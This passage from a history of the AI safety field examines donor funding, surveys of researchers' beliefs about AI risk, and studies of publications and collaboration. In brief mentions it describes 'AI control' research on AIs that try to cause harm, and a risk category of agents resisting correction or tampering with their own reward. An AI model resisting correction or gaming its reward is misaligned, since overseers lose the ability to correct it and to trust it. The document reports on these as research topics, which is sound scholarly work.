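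The numbers behind this case are weaker than they look. The dataset shows governance money rising 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but it omits 2019, when the Georgetown grant alone was three times as large as the 2023 total. It also shows that the money ran ahead of the research, but it measures research by counting preprints, which would miss the reports that policy institutes mostly publish.

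By contrast, the dataset shows interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) growing from 34 preprints in 2020 to 657 in 2025, with only about $1 million in grants over the whole period. The author found that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict, based on the field's overall ratio of papers to grant dollars.

Interpretability research grew mainly without money that donors had earmarked for it. Companies paid for much of it, and so did general grants that the dataset can't assign to a subject. Chris Olah published his influential "Circuits" work in March 2020 while he was at OpenAI, just as Open Philanthropy's three-year grant was ending. Donors had still wanted this research before most people did. In 2015 Open Philanthropy named transparency as one of the most promising topics, and Musk's programme paid Veloso to work on systems that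 explain their decisions.

Evaluations, which test whether a model can do dangerous things, also seem to have come before the money. A specialist group, ARC Evals, started work in 2022. The dataset has no grants for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million from then on, nearly all of it in two years. But much of that total is the entire budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, which also do other work.

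Redwood Research is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021, the year it was founded, and more in the next two years. By 2023 Redwood had an agenda for "AI control", which is research on how to prevent an AI from doing harm even if it is trying to. The money came first, but Open Philanthropy backed the team before the team had settled on this subject.

MIRI's history is the best evidence that donors couldn't dictate the field's agenda. Open Philanthropy has given MIRI $15.9 million, about 40% of the total on its list of larger donors. MIRI's work on ideal reasoning still became less prominent as the field turned to large neural networks. In 2024 MIRI itself moved from technical research to communications and policy.

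Donors and researchers were often the same people or close friends, so in all these cases it is hard to tell from the dates of payments who persuaded whom in private. Amodei, for example, helped Open Philanthropy to review applications for Musk's grants, advised it on promising research topics, co-wrote the field's best-known agenda and worked at the laboratory that got the largest early grant.

### Did donors manufacture the field?

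Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls AI safety a top-down creation of rich donors. In an article for Techdirt, she accuses effective altruism of attracting people with charity for the global poor and then moving them on to AI doom. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru writes in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety* that the movement's billionaires fund efforts to stop an imaginary apocalypse while speeding up a race to build harmful systems.

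Critics sometimes use figures that overstate funding for AI safety. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers close to effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025, but that total covers every cause they support, including global health.

Their best evidence is that the donors openly said they were trying to build a field. Open Philanthropy described the 2015 competition as a chance for "early-stage field-building", and Karnofsky wanted philanthropy to get more technically trained people working on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) said that applicants were asking to join "the new field of AI safety research".

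But researchers were working on the problem before the money came, so "manufactured" seems too strong. Weld and Etzioni published their safe planner in 1994, Omohundro his argument about drives in 2008, and Orseau and Ring their work on self-deceiving agents in 2011. Russell had been raising the subject in public since 2013. Karnofsky also spent years explaining why he wouldn't fund the cause, which would be odd if he had wanted to invent it.

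Defenders can also point to the 300 applications that arrived within a few months of Musk's gift, though these are harder to interpret. They may show that many researchers had been waiting for a chance to work on safety, or only that academics tend to apply for grants when they are offered. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, but wasn't sure that most would.

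Donors made the biggest difference to the size of the movement. Around 2014, MIRI and Bostrom's institute each ran on about $1 million a year, and without new donors they would probably have stayed small for much longer. The technical work inside the laboratories depended less on philanthropy, because DeepMind and Google already employed many of the people who did it. Musk and Altman started OpenAI for reasons unrelated to Open Philanthropy's grants.

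A newer complaint, made by Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, is that the movement and its donors have grown too close to the AI companies. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is an early example. Open Philanthropy justified it partly by arguing that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on safety.

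## What did most machine-learning researchers believe, and what changed minds?

Holden Karnofsky had assumed for years that AI researchers had good private reasons for ignoring the danger. David Krueger learned whether this was true by joining a leading laboratory. In late 2012, as he was giving up on a career in music, he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on neural networks. He had thought human-level AI was about a century away, but the lectures persuaded him that it might take only a couple of decades. The next year he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio ran one of the best deep-learning groups in the world.

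Krueger was already worried when he arrived. At college, a fan of the futurist Ray Kurzweil had persuaded him that AI would be the most important event in human history, and he had come across warnings online about an AI takeover. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned. Some of those he met looked forward to AI replacing humanity, but most hadn't thought much about the subject. Once, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would probably eat the Earth, and he remembers everyone looking at him as if he were crazy.

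The whole laboratory joined the discussion after *Superintelligence* came out. Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the danger. He then sent the interview to the group's mailing list, along with an article critical of the 2015 open letter, which he himself signed. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He thought the research agenda behind the letter understated the urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He also recommended Alexander Kruel's collected interviews with researchers. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

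Krueger remembers Bengio saying that people were worried because they read too much science fiction, and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Whales are a fair counterexample to the idea that bigger brains are automatically cleverer, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on that idea.

Krueger told the committee that human extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. He had an interest in saying so, since he was asking Canada to work for an international pause in AI development and his account shows him being right before his teachers were. The word "taboo" also doesn't fit well with a famous professor writing 11 emails to argue with a master's student. Krueger recalls that by about 2016, strangers at conferences would listen politely and then change the subject, which sounds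 more like indifference. But the people Karnofsky met in machine learning had mentioned fear as well as indifference.

Other leaders of the field were dismissive in public. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI's 2009 panel, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun didn't want to discuss human-level AI at all. According to Krueger, Bengio softened fairly quickly and came to think that a few people should work on the problem, but that other problems were more pressing.

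Ng and Bengio mainly objected to the timing. Nobody has to plan for crowding on Mars, because the planet is empty and would fill up slowly if it ever did. The comparison with AI fails if the danger could arrive quickly, or if preparing for it takes decades. Their objection would also lose its force if AI improved faster than they expected.

### Early polls

In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his brief report. One question asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. Of those who answered it, about half thought the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". A large minority therefore expressed some concern decades before the AI safety movement began.

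Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran a poll in 2012 and 2013, partly for *Superintelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Average chance of existential catastrophe |
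|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The overall average was 18%, but about two-thirds of the answers came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The two mainstream groups gave much lower figures. The most worried group was the people at the conferences on general intelligence, most of whom did technical work and were trying to build it, rather than philosophers.

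Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who didn't reply thought differently from those who did.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who had helped program Asimov's First Law in 1994, published a rival poll under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He asked only when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds of his respondents said it would take more than 25 years, and roughly a quarter said it would never arrive. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

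In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll. They wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change.

They were right about the question, but their own evidence was weak. They pointed out that more than half of the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could have been as few as 15 people. Etzioni apologised for quoting a researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data.

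### The same questions, three times

Better evidence comes from AI Impacts, the forecasting project that had won a small grant from Musk's programme. In 2016 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues sent a survey to 1,634 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions.

One question was about Russell's argument that a very capable machine will carry out its instructions to the letter, even when they don't match what people meant. Scott Alexander, who disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend, reported the 2016 answers on his blog Slate Star Codex. Seventy per cent of respondents thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63% thought it was less valuable to work on than other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.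 Alexander compared them to people who agree that the poor need money more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries.

A more charitable explanation is that they thought the problem was too far away to work on. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) asked researchers what people worried about AI had misunderstood. Seventy-four gave reasons. She summarised their main complaint as being that AI could handle only narrow, carefully specified tasks and that nobody knew how to make it general. Grace suspected that researchers also assumed nobody should worry about something decades away. If so, they would think that anyone worried about AI must expect it to become dangerous soon. Etzioni had made this assumption about Bostrom.

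*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the later results. Its questions about outcomes resemble Müller and Bostrom's, except that people had to imagine machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
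| Average chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Russell's problem is "very important" or among the most important in AI | 39% | – | 54% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

These are the only results that show change over time with much confidence. Researchers became more willing to call the problem important and to support safety research, but their typical estimate of the danger didn't change. The survey defined safety research broadly, as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI, so researchers who supported it didn't necessarily support work on superintelligence. Even in 2023, researchers didn't generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems.

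The 5% figure is less constant than the table suggests. Grace and colleagues report that a separate team asked researchers from the same two conferences nearly the same question in 2019 and got a median of 2%.

Comparisons with Müller and Bostrom are harder. Among the 100 most-cited authors, the average answer was 8%, and the later averages were 14% and 9%. That suggests no large change in ten years, though the 8% comes from 29 people, who were asked about machines that had to meet a lower standard. Alexander thought the 2016 answers looked much like those of the most-cited authors, but he was comparing medians with averages, and a few very worried people can raise an average a lot without moving the median.

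### Five per cent or three per cent?

Critics think the alarming questions in the AI Impacts surveys lead researchers to give alarming answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president, who liked some of the questions but thought the survey focused on how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

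Grace answered several objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%.

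That last finding is good evidence that the result didn't come from people already committed to worrying about AI, but it is also a reason to treat the result with caution. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject doesn't have a considered belief about it, and 5% may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Wording certainly affected the researchers' forecasts of dates. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. Their estimates of the danger varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% on four different questions.

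For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk.

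The two sides also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts prefers to quote 4%, which counts only the answers O'Donovan's team used.

These results are compatible, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and is certain that AI will spread fake news may well name fake news as the greater worry. False information also topped a list of eleven possible concerns in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3% is also less small when compared with the top answer, which only 11% gave, and another 4% named alignment and control. But so few researchers brought up extinction that it is hard to argue that most are preoccupied with it.

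### Had the sceptics heard the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether sceptical researchers knew what they were rejecting. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About a tenth were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that paid for his study.

Of the whole group, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them must also have had doubts, because 43% of the group thought such risks were generally overstated and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. And 63% knew nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot, except perhaps its name, while 77% knew as little about Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition".

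Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing safety research. For example, 41% of those who knew little about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems on tasks that people can't easily check, thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well. But most of the correlations are weak, and familiarity hardly predicted whether people thought researchers should be concerned. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

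Field's study also tested whether a short text could change people's views. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random: an excerpt from Russell, one from Bill Joy's essay of 2000, a dramatic forecast of rapid progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news story that didn't mention extinction. People found Russell the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their views. If ignorance were the main obstacle, Russell's excerpt should have helped. But a few minutes' reading is a weak intervention, and because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

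The newest expert survey suggests that estimates of AI risk depend heavily on beliefs about the speed of progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI was only a capable assistant by 2030, and at 10% if it could match or beat the best people at mental and physical work by then. These results aren't directly comparable with the AI Impacts series, because the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, and the question is about deaths.

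### What moved Bengio and Hinton?

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes how he changed his mind in 2023. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and understood the argument about machines with the wrong goals, but he still believed AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work so differently from existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

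When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. Then GPT-4 showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. This progress seemed to have come mainly from more computing power and data. He became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He signed a public letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, began to read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

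Language models changed Bengio's estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, and the new estimate made him take seriously an argument he had known for years. His essay begins the story with Russell's book, but he was already arguing about the same ideas with Krueger by 2015. For about eight years, the case that Bostrom, Russell and Krueger made to him wasn't enough to convince him.

The models alone weren't enough to change researchers' minds either. A chatbot that writes well doesn't show that a more powerful machine would resist control, and Bengio took that part of his concern from the older argument. LeCun saw the same progress and, according to Field, still puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

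Bengio also admits that he had been "looking the other way" because it is painful to think one's work may be contributing to something hugely destructive. This plausibly explains why builders of AI were slow to worry, though he adds that people on both sides, himself included, have biases.

The evidence on Hinton is more limited. Bengio summarises a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023, comparing brains with digital computers. People pass on what they know through speech, at about 39 bits a second. Computers calculate exactly, and one model can transfer what it has learned to another enormously faster, so a machine that learned by the same principles as a person would automatically surpass people. This argument comes from the engineering of neural networks and shows no obvious influence from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. It explains why Hinton expected machines to overtake us, but not what first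 made him afraid of them.

Unlike Bengio, the typical researcher came to expect powerful AI sooner without seeing it as more dangerous. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The second survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the old and new ones held similar views, so this probably doesn't explain the drop.

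Nearly all of the growth in support for safety research came before the 2022 survey closed that August, so ChatGPT, released that November, can't explain it either. By August, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was six years old and the leading laboratories had safety teams, which may have made the subject look more like ordinary research. The surveys included no question about why people had changed their minds.

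### The statement on extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other AI researchers signed it. Unlike the 2015 letter, the statement mentioned extinction. It gave no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it in good conscience.

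Krueger, by then a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian committee that he had initiated the statement. If so, it was started by a machine-learning researcher, though one who already feared extinction when he entered the field. Bengio thanks Krueger in his essay about changing his mind.

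## What do publications show about who set the research agenda?

Papers can show safety work that surveys of researchers' beliefs miss, because someone who never thought about superintelligence may still have spent a career making machines safer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on both philosophy and software, argues in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that a narrow focus on extreme risks sidelines the engineers "who are already fixing today's brittle systems". If their work counts as AI safety, the field existed before people from outside AI research joined it.

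### The engineers' own tradition

The oldest part of this tradition is system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer and the field's best-known theorist, stresses that an accident can happen even when no part breaks. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, when the software registered a brief false signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

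Formal verification uses mathematical proof where engineers often rely on testing. Programmers and chip designers used it long before anyone tried it on neural networks. For a program that labels pictures, one might try to prove that every picture within a small distance ε of a given one gets the same label. The proof covers all of those pictures, which are too many to test, but nothing further away, such as the same picture upside down.

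Safe reinforcement learning gives a learning agent a limit as well as a goal:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

A delivery robot might earn reward for speed while its designers also track how often it bumps into someone. If they subtracted these collisions from the reward, the robot could make up for a collision with a few extra deliveries. If they instead set a separate limit, d, on collisions, extra deliveries could not make up for exceeding it.

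Other researchers worked on inputs that mislead a system. By 2004 they were studying how spammers could alter messages to get past a filter that learns. In 2013 a team that included Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI, found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. A common defence is to choose the network's settings by this rule:

minimise the average, over all examples, of the largest error an attacker can cause

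The training program searches for the most damaging small change to each example, then adjusts the network so that it gets the altered example right.

This work grew out of aerospace accidents, software bugs, control theory and spam, not fear of superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) report in *AI Safety for Everyone* that earlier research on safer learning agents mainly addressed technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, and that only recent studies explicitly try to match a machine's goals to people's. The safety movement's 2015 research agenda borrowed verification and security from computer science, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledged a sizable existing literature on two of its five problems.

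But engineers in these traditions didn't generally ask what to do about a machine that has its own reasons to resist correction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro focused on that problem.

### Sorting 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tried to find out what safety researchers study. On 1 November 2023 they finished searching two academic databases for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning along with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". This gave them 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a reason for the work, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 by type of risk. The table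 lists the types from most to least common.

| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on corrupted or mislabelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its decisions |
| Misspecified systems | Designers get the requirements wrong |
| Lack of control | An agent's goals don't match people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | A learning agent breaks a rule while trying things out |
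| Adversarial attacks | Someone designs an input to fool the system |
| Changing conditions | A system meets situations unlike its training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent resists correction or tampers with its own reward |

The largest group of papers is about ordinary failures. The few papers about existential risk are in the smallest group, along with mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long history of making technology safe, and that its breadth is a reason not to equate it with preventing extinction.

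The search method made this result more likely. "Robust" is a standard word in statistics and engineering, so searching for it returns many papers on noisy data. The databases mostly leave out preprints, and the review excluded internet forums, where the movement did much of its early work. The movement's concerns also appear outside the bottom row. The fourth group includes work on machines with the wrong goals and one of the best-known papers on training language models with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues had developed that method partly out of concern about misaligned AI.

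In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later added 1,397 papers to the first study's 383, using work from individual researchers and about 35 organisations, including MIRI, Bostrom's institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. They collected the papers by hand, partly because no peer-reviewed conference dealt exclusively with AI safety. Misspecified systems, such as models that fit one dataset too closely or tests that measure the wrong thing, replaced noise and outliers as the top category. The categories had also changed, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable. Still, the first study's choice of sources seems to be part of the reason the field appeared mainly concerned with noisy data.

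### Three definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would say that the argument over these papers turns on what "AI safety" means. They compare three definitions.

| Definition | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | All research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Work with other aims, such as justice for people already harmed |
| Catastrophic | Research on catastrophic risks from future systems | Most work on bias, privacy and misinformation |
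| Engineering | Research that uses the methods of safety engineering | Philosophical arguments about machines' goals, and many proposals for regulation |

They defend the first definition, and judge all three by whether each explains why the field's main topics belong together and whether using it would help reduce harm. They argue that the catastrophic definition does badly on the first test because the same research often applies to small and large harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The engineering definition fails because it excludes a central question of the field, whether intelligent machines would have reason to seek power.

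One could object that a broad definition would draw money and attention away from the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes could still come first if it reduced more harm than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't.

Who counts as a founder of the field depends largely on how the field is defined. The engineering definition excludes Bostrom's best-known arguments, although many people say he helped start the field. Under the broad definition, Timnit Gebru, one of the movement's fiercest critics, is a contributor because she and Joy Buolamwini showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

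However, Harding and Kirk-Giannini are proposing how people *should* use the term, and the most useful definition for dividing up grants today needn't match what anyone meant twenty years ago. They also say that the meaning concerned with catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". So the movement has a good claim to the name, even if engineers were doing much of the work earlier.

### Who writes papers with whom

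If engineers and the movement had grown into one field, people who study different kinds of harm would probably work together. Roytburg and Miller tested whether researchers in AI safety work with those in AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and other social effects of AI.

The researchers searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial, this search wrongly flagged 41% of unrelated papers as safety research, so they had a language model check each paper's main topic. That left 6,442 papers. Papers with only safety terms counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms counted as pure ethics, and the other 609 counted as mixed. The researchers classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers together.

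Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same side. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to these labels, the figure would have been about 50%. The divide is therefore real, but the calculation exaggerates it. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. Those rates imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one across the divide, which puts 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83%, within a side. The figures are consistent only if authors with a mixed record are left out, and they make up 51% of the authors in the network. However, a single paper with a term from each list is enough for an author to count as mixed.

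Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers depends on a few well-connected authors. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most connections, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 90.7%.

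Their own check weakens this conclusion. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the effect arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others. The distances between researchers also weaken the conclusion. Five steps through the network connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, less than the 21.5% expected by chance, but they connect only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers.

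Roytburg and Miller's study can't show who set the research agenda, partly because they took their safety terms from surveys organised around the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. Research that followed another agenda was therefore less likely to be counted as safety research.

AI safety and AI ethics research may be getting closer in subject matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers year by year and found them growing more alike, mostly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. They warn that some of this may be because researchers are using AI to write, which makes their prose more alike.

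### What a citation can show

Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers instead of citations because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence. But a citation does prove that an author knew a work existed by a certain date, and a paper's citations together show which body of research its authors wanted to join. About nine in ten references in *Concrete Problems* are to machine learning and related fields, which shows that its authors wanted machine-learning researchers to read it as their own kind of work.

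Publications are much worse at showing why somebody took up a problem. In the paper on learning from human preferences, Christiano and colleagues cited Bostrom for the danger and earlier machine-learning papers for the method. Counting citations would give the method more weight because it needed more references, but worry about misaligned goals may have been why they did the work at all. Conversations leave even less of a trace. Dario Amodei joined a phone call about the Singularity Institute in 2011, for example, but the call doesn't appear in any bibliography.

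An idea's influence can also become harder to see once it succeeds. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that people stop citing the source of an idea when it becomes common knowledge. This may be happening to learning from human feedback. In one count, the number of preprints on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard way to train chatbots. An engineer can now use it without knowing that it had anything to do with controlling powerful AI.

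Funding also affects citation counts. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) studied papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that those funded by large technology companies had greater citation impact and were more insular. These companies may fund better research, or their papers may get more attention. Either way, a high citation count for a paper from OpenAI or Google partly reflects where its authors worked.

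### From philosophy to technical work

The July 2026 dataset of events in AI safety sorts them by subject and doesn't use citations. "Foundations and strategy", which includes philosophy, forecasting and the theory of ideal agents, made up 67% of events in 2005–2013 but only 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety research rose to about 60%. These shares suggest that philosophers started the field and engineers later took it over.

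The first figure, 67%, could easily change because it represents six of only nine events from 2005 to 2013. Every entry up to 2012 is the founding of an organisation, such as Bostrom's institute or DeepMind. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, Legg's thesis, and Orseau and Ring's study of self-deceiving agents are missing, and the dataset begins too late to include Weld and Etzioni. Three more technical entries would cut the share to half. Philosophy's share also seems to have fallen mainly because everything else grew. The dataset has 82 events for 2024–2026, excluding grants and other payments, and 6% of them is about five, nearly as many as in the first period.

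The direction of the change is still believable, since Bostrom's institute has closed and MIRI has turned from research to policy work.

But the subject can change while the people stay the same. Paul Christiano wrote about logic with Yudkowsky and later trained neural networks, so he could appear under philosophy in one period and technical work in the next. The dataset does sort events by the type of organisation or person involved, and in the last period researchers account for 29% of them, industry for 26% and governments for 24%. But these labels give a person's current job, not how they came to the subject.

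### Forums, forecasts and prizes

Ahmed and colleagues studied how people come to AI safety by examining four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

One account opens with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about the future of humanity, and looks for a career that will do the most good. The student ends up building language models at a technology company and reading the community's papers on safety in the evenings. By then, the student is an insider by any definition. A count of publications would record the student as a machine-learning researcher but leave out the earlier influence of the campus group, the book and the online debates.

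Ahmed and colleagues say that each activity helps the others. Forecasts might give people a reason to hurry, career advisers might point them to useful jobs, prizes might attract newcomers to particular problems, and papers might give everyone something to discuss on the forums. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre that hosted a talk on the project, says in its notice that members' spread through industry, universities and policy organisations "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

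"Ensures" is too strong. The student is hypothetical, and a study of one community can't show how many safety researchers took this route or how many would have taken up the subject anyway. Some people do resemble the student. David Krueger, for example, was worried about AI before he began training in machine learning, though the community that could recruit him was much smaller then.

The training has since become much more organised. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. MATS now rejects nearly as large a share of applicants as Harvard does. Much of the money for such programmes comes from a small group of donors close to effective altruism.

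### The charge of insularity

These institutions let newcomers find training, money and readers without joining a university department. Critics think this has cut the field off from outside criticism. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be suspicious of the community, as if its members were "trying to recruit you to their religion".

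Some of the separation was deliberate. In 2023 Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities had told him they didn't publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, accepts people who have won the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to be admitted.

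Friendship, marriage and money connect the same people. METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, grew out of an organisation that Christiano founded. He later became head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, and he is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith. Transformer's article criticises a community whose main donor also funds Transformer, which makes it more credible on this point than a defence would have been.

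Insularity can waste effort. Researchers who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. Insularity may also narrow the agenda. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blames Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. His criticism applies more to Anthropic than to the grantmakers, who earmarked very little money for interpretability.

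Another worry is that alignment results aren't independently verified. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares alignment research with safety engineering, whose practitioners expect such verification. A pilot count apparently found none in ten alignment papers. That sample is enough to suggest that the practice is uncommon, since the statistical range for its true rate goes no higher than 28%, but one person did all the coding. The count would be more informative alongside a similar one for ordinary machine learning, which has had its own trouble with results that others can't reproduce.

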